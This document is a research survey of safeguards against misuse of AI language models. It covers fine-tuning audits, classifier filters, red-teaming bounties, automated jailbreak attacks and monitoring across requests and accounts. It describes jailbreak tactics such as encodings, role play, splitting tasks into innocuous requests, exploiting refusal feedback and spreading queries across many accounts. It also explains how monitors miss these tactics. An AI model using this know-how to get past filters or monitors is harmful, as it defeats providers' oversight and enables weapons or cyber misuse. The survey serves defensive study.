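In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect adversarial fine-tuning. The agent can read the training examples and query both the original and the fine-tuned model. It ends each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider blocks models that score at or above a threshold, so this defence also has an adjustable strictness.

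The team trained eight harmful models and five harmless ones through OpenAI's service. The harmful models were made with known attacks whose examples pass ordinary moderation individually. With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, giving 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows the detection rate for harmful models at three false positive rates.

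| What the auditor could use | 0% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| The same, with the test adapted to the training data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
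| All tools, including summaries of the whole dataset | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Adapting the test made a large difference. Several models seemed fairly safe until the agent questioned them in the form their training data suggested. The summaries let the agent find harmful examples that made up 1% of a large, otherwise harmless dataset, which it would probably have missed by reading only a few lines. The agent also worked out some encodings from the training examples and used them to question the model.

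The false positive rates are rough, because a rate of 1% means one false alarm in 100 audits. With all tools, allowing that one false alarm raised the number of detections from 10 to 90. The audits of harmless data covered only five datasets, some of them deliberately difficult, such as one in Kashmiri and one of insecure code written for teaching. A provider with thousands of customers might see a very different rate.

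Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very helpful or coherent. Egler and colleagues also point out that a strong enough auditor can jailbreak a harmless model and then attribute the result to the training. Whether to block an honest customer whose data has slightly weakened the model's refusals is a policy question, and the measured false positive rate depends on the answer.

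Repeating the audit made the scores more reliable. A second agent reviewed ten audits that had used only the training examples and questions to both models. It detected 49.4% of harmful cases with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. Ten audits cost more than one, but a provider needs to run them only once per model, before release, whereas it has to filter every request.

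Fine-tuning jobs are also much rarer than requests, which makes false alarms easier to handle. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 jobs are malicious. At the rates for all tools, the agent would flag about 100 harmless jobs and five or six malicious ones. Only one alert in 19 would be correct, but people could review every alert.

At the average detection rate of 56.2%, an attacker who submitted three jobs would have an 82% chance of getting at least one through if each audit were independent, unless the provider closed the account after the first detection. The agent caught every attack at least once, but it least often detected one whose training data contained no hint of its purpose. The team failed to distract the agent with misleading examples, though they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

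Strict filters can also hinder auditors. Egler and colleagues used Sonnet 4 because Claude Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to engage with encoded text or with material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

### Filtering the fine-tuned model in use

A provider can keep filtering after it releases the model. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, to answer harmful requests in seven encodings. They then used these copies to compare four ways of filtering after release.

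| Filter | Encoded harmful requests detected, by encoding |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0–0.2% |
| A separate, more capable language model | 46–100% |
| The fine-tuned model judging its own input | 87–99.9% |
| A probe on the model's activations | 97–100% |

The separate language model caught everything in five of the encodings and did worse on two that look like poetry. The fine-tuned model can decode every encoding it has learned, but an attacker who controls its training could train it to give false verdicts. The probe avoids both problems, and it generalised to encodings that weren't in its training data. Youstra and colleagues describe its false positive rate as low to moderate. On harmless fine-tuned models, the probe correctly classified at least 99.6% of test prompts, counting harmless and openly harmful ones together.

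This test has a gap similar to the one in the laboratory test of Llama Guard 4 on Base64. The team didn't send harmless encoded requests to the models that had learned the encodings, so the probe may have partly detected the encoding instead of the harm. They also didn't test attackers who adapt to the probe. Davies and colleagues' argument also applies here, since requests to a fine-tuned model and its answers can each look ordinary when a filter reads them separately.

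Microsoft applies its default content filters to all the OpenAI models it hosts except Whisper, which transcribes speech. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. But the request classifiers it describes are for GPT-5 and later models, and the models available for supervised fine-tuning belong to the older GPT-4.1 family.

### Restricting who may fine-tune

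The simplest defence is to stop offering fine-tuning to new customers. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs. The published timeline doesn't include a reason, so this may not be a safety measure. Still, an attacker can no longer open an account to use the service, even if their training data would pass the filters.

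Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. Until then, anyone who trained a harmful model that passed the earlier checks can still use it, and only a filter on its requests and answers can stop it from giving harmful answers.

With *Together Post-Training*, Together AI offers to turn open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi into custom models that the customer owns. This falls outside the high-restriction threat model because the customer holds the weights.

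## Expert red-teaming of models guarded by classifiers

In red-teaming, a company asks skilled people to attack its system and report what they find. In a bug bounty, it pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Unlike a fixed list of attacks, these testers can try something else when a filter blocks them. They also have a stated goal and a reason to carry on after a failure, so they resemble a determined attacker more closely than the published jailbreaks used in laboratory tests do. Their results still depend on how skilled they are, how long they try and what the company counts as a success.

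Most of these programmes look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who introduced Anthropic's filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that such techniques pose the greatest danger because they could help a novice through a long scientific process. A novice can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one and needs detailed help at nearly every step, so a single answer would be of little use.

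### From written rules to two classifiers

The method starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes both forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and permit explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The permitted categories help to keep the classifiers from refusing too much. Sharma and colleagues then turn the rules into filters in five steps:

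1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The team adds a large pool of harmless requests and answers, which it collects from contractors rather than from users.
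5. The team trains one language model on this material as an input filter and another as an output filter.

The input classifier also learns to block requests that set up a code for the answer, the tactic behind the private-code theorem of Glukhov and colleagues. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate crosses a threshold. To cover a new kind of harm, the team can rewrite the rules and generate new examples from which the classifiers learn the wider policy, rather than just lowering the threshold.

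### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

The first bounty tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 of them actively participated over two months. Participants all received the same ten forbidden questions and a description of the system. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions their jailbreak got the model to answer.

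A language model graded the answers against a checklist drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's answers. For most of the programme, testers could revise a submission once after learning which of their answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports included answers to all ten questions, though nine included answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report included answers to more than five. They estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400), which is why Anthropic says more than 3,000 hours.

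The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could run a general assistant that refuses so often, so the prototype's resistance to red-teaming is weak evidence of what a usable filter can withstand.

The testers' best results mostly came from weaknesses in the grading. Some testers reworded a question until it sounded innocent, while others elicited very long answers that scored well because of their length. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The team left it out of the results because the classifier had worked correctly, although an attacker on a public service would still have benefited from the fault.

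Sharma and colleagues then replayed a tenth of the testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% of the time on one with it, so trained refusals stopped very little. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. Even without classifiers, the rates were low, probably because so many testers had changed the meaning of the questions.

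An improved version of the classifiers, built for the same policy, let through even fewer of these prompts and refused about 1.74% of traffic instead of 44%. The comparison favours the newer version because the testers had developed their prompts against the older one. Even so, changing the threshold alone couldn't have reduced both successful jailbreaks and refusals.

### The automated test

The best-known figures for Constitutional Classifiers come from another system, which covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic says it generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks and some designed to get around classifiers. It reports that adding the classifiers reduced the share of successful attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

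The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to be statistically significant. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The fall from the prototype's 44% to 0.38% reflects a narrower policy as well as better classifiers, so 1.74% is the fairer figure to compare with 44%.

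At a success rate of 4.4%, hundreds of the prompts still worked. No single way of transforming a request got answers to all ten test questions, but the prompts couldn't be adapted to the classifiers.

### A week of public attacks

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. Together, the 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions and spent about 3,700 hours.

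Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It called another's technique borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of an answer and adapt the method to some of the questions. The company paid the four a total of $55,000. The most successful strategies combined familiar disguises, such as encodings, role play and harmless substitutes for incriminating words.

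Anthropic says the challenge was easier in two ways than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions in practice. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't act against people who kept triggering them.

The week may also have been too short to find everything. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, and the successes came three days later. The prizes may have attracted better attackers or persuaded people to persist, or the attackers may have just needed the time.

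In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic later announced larger rewards, up to $25,000, for a universal jailbreak of an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues report tests of a system with separate input and output classifiers on the same model. After an average of 27 hours of work, testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

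### Reading both sides of the exchange

Cunningham and colleagues built their exchange classifier to stop the reconstruction and output obfuscation attacks described earlier, which exploited the separation between the two classifiers. To compare the old and new systems at the same rate of false alarms, they set the thresholds so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per query in the new system, an improvement that came from better information rather than a stricter threshold.

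The exchange classifier took a lot of computing power to run, so the team put a smaller classifier in front of it, forming a two-stage cascade. The small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier passed on about 10% of traffic. It can be very strict because a false alarm at this stage uses some computing time rather than causing a refusal. It also has to be strict because the larger classifier never receives an attack that the small one misses.

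In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. The probe multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights and sums the results to get a harm score. It adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations to answer. The system averages the score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. If the average crosses a threshold, an external classifier scores the exchange, and the final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

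Cunningham and colleagues tested the components on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together did better than either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also says that a model's internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final answer. These tests can't confirm this, because the red-teamers who wrote the exchanges weren't trying to deceive a probe.

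### One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts

The team then invited people to attack the complete system, with rewards of up to $35,000. Testers again had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to at least six of them, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table compares four systems and shows how much computation each uses relative to the pair of separate classifiers.

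| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Refusals in real traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

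Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing that Claude Opus 4 needs to serve its users.

The refusal rate comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. The probe flagged 5.5% of the traffic for a closer look, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, so about 99% of the flagged exchanges would have gone ahead. The 0.05% includes any harmful requests that the system caught.

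Anthropic reports this 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of 2025, but the earlier figure came from a small sample and a filter for chemical weapons alone. The drop from 0.073% to 0.050%, about a third, is a closer comparison. On either comparison, the newer system blocks fewer harmless requests and has yielded fewer serious weaknesses per query. A stricter threshold on the old classifiers couldn't have achieved both. Among the three newer systems, the final one refuses the most.

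The differences in robustness are less certain than they appear in the table, because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the final system were as easy to break per query as the separate classifiers, a result at least this good would still occur about 15% of the time. If it were as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, such a result would occur about half the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the separate classifiers, a result that good would occur less than 5% of the time.

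The absence of a universal jailbreak is even weaker evidence. Testers found four such jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers. At that rate, testers would find none in 198,000 queries about a third of the time. All these calculations treat the discoveries as independent, although testers can learn from their earlier attempts.

The rules also changed between rounds. For the cascade and the final system, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and grading checklists, raised the top reward, and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. Better information and higher rewards should have helped testers find universal jailbreaks, but the lower payments may have discouraged them from reporting partial ones, including attacks that answer six questions, which the table counts.

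### What the testers were asked to find

The choice of questions can matter as much as the number of hours spent red-teaming. In the first bounty, only four reports succeeded on the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. A company that picked ten questions like the hardest would have reported a much stronger defence with the same filter. Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that a real attacker would need answered.

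The result also depends on the threshold for success. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first bounty, but nine reports contained answers to at least seven of the ten questions in half the detail of an unguarded model, close to what the later tests would call a high-risk vulnerability. For an attacker who needs only a few answers, those nine reports matter more than the lack of a universal jailbreak. Disguising a request can also make the model's answers less accurate, so a jailbreak that passes the grader may still mislead its user.

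The payment rule may have led some testers to stop early. Testers in the first bounty earned their reward once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might find more powerful attacks if given enough incentive.

Results also depend on the testers' skill. No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the table therefore covers only the bounty's participants.

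### OpenAI's layered monitors

OpenAI also uses a fast classifier to decide which conversations need closer inspection. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on three models released in July, the classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a "safety reasoner", a language model trained for the task, compares the answer with a written list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this first stage checks for a topic, whereas theirs checks for signs of a jailbreak.

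In higher-risk uses of the two larger models, additional classifiers monitor the model's activations while it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer until another check determines whether to block it. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly cause concern, and it offers vetted researchers a more permissive version of the filter.

On a deliberately difficult test set, the two-stage system caught 94.8% of high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. These figures come without a false positive rate, so it is unclear whether the filter recognises harm well or is just strict.

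OpenAI made the cybersecurity filter much stricter. The company says the safeguards on Sol, the largest of the three models, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. It concedes that this inconveniences harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got past the stricter filter. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. The institute had grey-box access, including the exact wording of the policy, the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the classifiers' real-time verdicts. Ordinary attackers see none of this and would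 presumably need longer. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it was told about, but the institute expects further testing to uncover similar ones.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 GPU hours. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak let the model complete 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, almost the same as without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack's success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI had studied the attack and strengthened the safeguards.

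### A more resistant model behind the filter

For its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concentrated on trained refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, without filters, the model refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacking programs had written the prompts to defeat earlier models, so the comparison was bound to favour the newer model, although half came from a program that OpenAI hadn't used in training.

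OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also describes tests of the model and its filters together. Four private red-teaming companies had grey-box access, including feedback on which layer had blocked a request. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock behaviour that the policies forbid without badly weakening the model. However, OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that drew out help with exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), and the company then took measures against these jailbreaks.

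The same system card includes a test that separates strictness from quality. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent the guarded systems some requests that they should refuse and some that they should answer.

| System | Refused, of requests it should refuse | Answered, of harmless requests | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% | about 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% | about 2.6 |

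Astra refused more requests from both groups than its predecessor did, but it was no better at telling the groups apart, as the last column (calculated from the other two) shows. OpenAI's own tests of the model without filters give a better result. Safe responses to the most severe biology requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, while unnecessary refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.1% to 2.2%, so d′ increased by about 1. SecureBio's and OpenAI's tests use different requests and define refusal differently, and SecureBio counts vague answers as refusals.

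### Hours until experts break through

The AI Security Institute also tracks how long its own experts need to break a model's safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Xander Davies compared two models released six months apart. The older one took about 10 minutes to break with a publicly known attack, and the newer one took more than seven hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference in expert effort at a factor of 40 and says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

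Davies attributes most of the improvement to deliberate investment in classifiers and safety training. More capable models tend to be somewhat harder to jailbreak, but the effect is small by comparison. The gains are also limited to certain kinds of harm. On one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other kinds of harm took about 10 minutes. Jailbreaking recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. A company can therefore truthfully report that its model resisted jailbreaks on weapons questions for thousands of hours, even if users post other harmful answers from the same model on release day.

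Davies calls time a rough metric. The institute's experts have practised for years, and a method that took them seven hours to develop may take minutes to use again. The seven hours this specialist team took to succeed also can't be compared directly with the 1,700 hours in Anthropic's bounties, which are the combined effort of many people who worked separately, most of whom found nothing.

A long discovery time protects a service only if attackers have to find jailbreaks by hand. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

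## Repeated probing and monitoring across requests

An automated attack can continue for as long as someone pays for the queries, so a low success rate per attempt may not protect a service for long. The formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^k, shows how quickly the chance of at least one success grows over k independent attempts, even when the success rate p is small.

In the worked threshold model, a threshold of 2 lets through only 2.3% of direct requests, but an attacker who sends ten has a 21% chance of getting at least one past the filter. At the stricter threshold of 1, 31% of disguised requests pass, and ten attempts give a 97.5% chance of at least one success. When the pass rate is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs. An even chance of success takes about 30 attempts at a 2.3% pass rate and about 60 at half that rate, which is little extra work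 for an attacker who uses a program to send the requests.

Real attempts aren't independent. Some requests never pass, however often the attacker sends them. Suppose 90% of requests can't get through and the other 10% pass 23% of the time. The average is still 2.3%, but ten attempts at a randomly chosen request succeed only 9% of the time, and no number of attempts can raise that above 10%. Learning from failures instead raises the success rate. An attacker whose chance of success starts at 2.3% and rises by two percentage points after each failure has about a 70% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

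The success rate of single jailbreak attempts poorly predicts how well a filter will withstand a persistent attacker. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues instead use the effort needed to evade the safeguards to estimate how much the AI system adds to the risk.

### What a refusal reveals

An attacker who gets a refusal learns at least that this version of the request failed. If the reply also shows which component refused, the attacker knows which safeguard they still have to bypass.

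In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack whose only feedback was whether the filter had flagged a request. The institute's paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that the attack produced a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers with 660,000 queries, for about $330, on accounts exempt from bans. In *STACK* (2026), a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues attacked a pipeline built from open models and could tell which component had refused. Their attack used about 500 hours of computing on high-end AI chips and succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 0% for a standard attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave attackers knowledge of the defences and ample computing power. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defences,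 many of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

The filters in FAR.AI's test were strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, but attackers still got past them. However, none of these attackers risked losing an account, so the results show how well filters work when nobody acts on failed attempts. The institute's attack also takes skill, since a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help.

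McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike. When a classifier blocks a request, the model could write the refusal. The service could also run every request through all the stages, even after an early one flags it, so that response times don't reveal which stage it was. Running every stage uses computing power that an input filter would otherwise save, and uniform refusals leave honest users without an explanation. Anthropic tells developers when a classifier has declined a request, and users can now see its fallbacks too.

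Hiding the component would not have stopped the institute's attack, which worked without that information. McKenzie and colleagues also developed an attack on a substitute pipeline. On the real pipeline, it achieved 33% of the goals with at most 40 queries per goal. They had chosen the best versions of the attack by testing them on the target's individual filters, so an attacker without that access might do worse. Still, a monitor has much less to detect in 40 queries than in 660,000.

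### Counting flags

An attacker who succeeds with 2.3% of attempts fails about 42 times for every success, and the provider can record those failures. The AI Security Institute recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone.

A stricter filter can make the pattern clearer because the same probing produces more flags. Suppose every account in the worked threshold model sends 20 requests a day. The provider sets the number of flags that triggers a review so that fewer than one ordinary account in 1,000 would reach it by chance. Attackers' disguised requests score 1.5 on average. Security engineers' harmless requests average 1 because of their subject, and everyone else's requests average 0.

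| Filter threshold | Flags that trigger a review | Attackers reviewed | Security engineers reviewed | Other users reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 39% | 8% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 4 | 91% | 39% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 10 | 98% | 59% | 0.04% |

Lowering the filter's threshold from 3 to 2 raises the average number of flags per attacker from 1.3 to 6.2 a day, and the share of attackers who come up for review from 39% to 91%. Most of their disguised requests still pass the filter at a threshold of 2, so the benefit comes mainly from keeping a record of the requests it catches.

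False positives dilute this signal. If they were spread evenly across honest users, the provider could require more flags before a review, as the table shows for ordinary accounts. The security engineers are harder to deal with because the filter wrongly flags the same people repeatedly. In a service with a million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers and 10,000 to security engineers, one reviewed account in 29 would belong to an attacker at a threshold of three flags, and one in 65 at a threshold of one.

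The provider can flag some requests without blocking them. For example, it could block at a threshold of 3 and record flags at 2, which would give the monitor more evidence without interrupting any more honest users.

Recording can also fail when blocking does. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use disabled both blocking and recording on the platforms through which contractors gave feedback on Claude. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic kept no flags on about 133 million exchanges, so it had to search the raw transcripts to find misuse. A later review flagged 1,197 exchanges, nearly all from staff or red-teamers.

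Counting also doesn't help if an attack leaves the scores unchanged. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examines a monitor that adds up harmfulness scores over a conversation and raises an alarm when the total is too high. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of the conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak and in 15% of the others. The attacks divided harmful tasks into polite requests that added almost nothing to the total. Making the monitor stricter would mostly have produced more false alarms.

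### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's monitor that flags conversations without blocking them. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also includes a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

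The assessment takes little extra computing because the model has just processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (iFeng), puts the extra computing at less than 2%. It adds that users can't see the assessment, which doesn't become part of the later conversation.

Anthropic reports that, at a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones among them. These figures don't account for any misuse that the stronger classifier misses.

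A false positive rate of 1% would be high for a filter that blocks, at 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final red-teamed system would have refused. It matters less for a filter that runs in the background, because the company can wait for several flags before it acts. iFeng reports that the system groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to Anthropic's safety staff. If false flags were independent, an honest account with 20 conversations a day would collect three or more on about one day in 1,000. An attacker with 20 harmful conversations would collect about 16 flags. The gap would be smaller for someone like the security engineers, whose honest work often looks suspicious.

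Background monitoring also gives the attacker no feedback. iFeng reports that when Anthropic tried using self-assessment to block attacks, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what had triggered a block and try something else. A silent flag lets the attack continue, so the provider learns more but also gives some harmful answers.

At the same false positive rate, the method flagged about 16% of violations with the smallest of four models and 96% with the largest. Removing examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data hardly reduced detection of either, which suggests that self-assessment can catch kinds of misuse it wasn't trained on. Because the same model answers requests and assesses the conversation, a disguise that gets Claude to answer might also get it to rate the conversation as harmless.

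Zhang and colleagues say that since Anthropic began using self-assessment in June, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. iFeng reported one case in which it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

### Rate limits, bans and identity checks

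A rate limit slows every attacker, including one whose requests the filter never flags. At 1,000 requests a day, one account would need almost two years to send the 660,000 queries in the institute's attack.

Bans raise the attacker's costs further. The institute expects that repeated flags would get a standard account banned. If the filter flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the provider closed each account after 100 flags, the attacker would use up 3,300 accounts. At $10 each to set up, they would cost $33,000, a hundred times as much as the queries. If a stricter filter flagged three-quarters of the queries, the attacker would need about 5,000 accounts. The attacker might also need more queries to get past the stricter filter, but the provider would close more honest users' accounts under the same rule.

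Like an immediate block, an immediate ban lets the attacker guess which request caused it. Delaying the ban hides the cause but gives the attacker more time.

Good identity checks make it harder to replace a closed account. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the roughly 50,000 contractors whose conversations went unrecorded. In a report quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out people intent on chemical or biological misuse.

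Staff can also review conversations afterward. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and attempts at biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared some of it with authorities and other companies. A review can't take back an answer, so it does little to stop someone who needs only one. It is more useful against a hacking campaign that lasts for weeks, or a novice who needs help at every step of a long process.

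Reviewers can't read all of a large service's traffic. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues propose condensing that traffic into layers of summaries. They describe the method as early research.

Some business customers don't allow Anthropic to retain their conversations, which makes it hard to look for patterns over time. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a system for these customers entered public beta in November. It looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

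### Attackers with many accounts

An attacker can keep each account's flag count low by splitting requests across many accounts. Some groups already do this to copy a model by collecting its answers, a practice called distillation. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites Anthropic's report of an operation that relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day.

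At that pace, the institute's 660,000 queries would take 22 days, and each account would send about 120 of them. But unlike distillation, which can use requests that no filter would flag, probing a filter produces flags. If the filter flagged half of the queries, each account would still receive about 60 flags. Reducing the average to two flags per account would take 165,000 accounts.

Providers try to link such accounts through payment, network and device data. If they succeed, they can count the flags together and ban the whole group. A determined attacker can hide these connections, leaving providers with only the content of the requests. Khilar tested what a monitor can detect from content alone by adding simulated distillation campaigns to real chat logs. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none of the campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with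 similar shifts in topic detected straightforward campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

These results came from small groups in which the attacker controlled 14–50% of the accounts. When the attacker's share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught the campaigns and kept false alarms low. On a large service, the share could be far smaller.

Harmless users also act in groups. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company that tests a model from ten accounts looks much like a distillation campaign. The content of requests is more useful when the provider has already identified some of the accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96–100% of all the accounts in the campaign, although this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and set its thresholds with hindsight.

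The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) scores each request for suspicion and groups it with requests from other accounts that have similar content. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The monitor can therefore catch an attack spread across several accounts even if the provider doesn't know that the accounts are connected.

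The team tested the monitor on cyberattacks that AI agents had divided among separate accounts, with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. It caught 65.8% of the attacks, compared with 55% for a monitor that judged each conversation alone. Both monitors refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations. That rate is roughly 30 times the share of all traffic that Anthropic's final red-teamed system would have refused.

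Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user identities. The monitor unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because the testers reused variants of the same attack under different identities. Its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and a public service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

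## A strict filter in public use: Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic deployed an unusually strict filter for public use. Users, a well-known jailbreaker and the US government all responded within four days, and Anthropic has revised the filter several times since.

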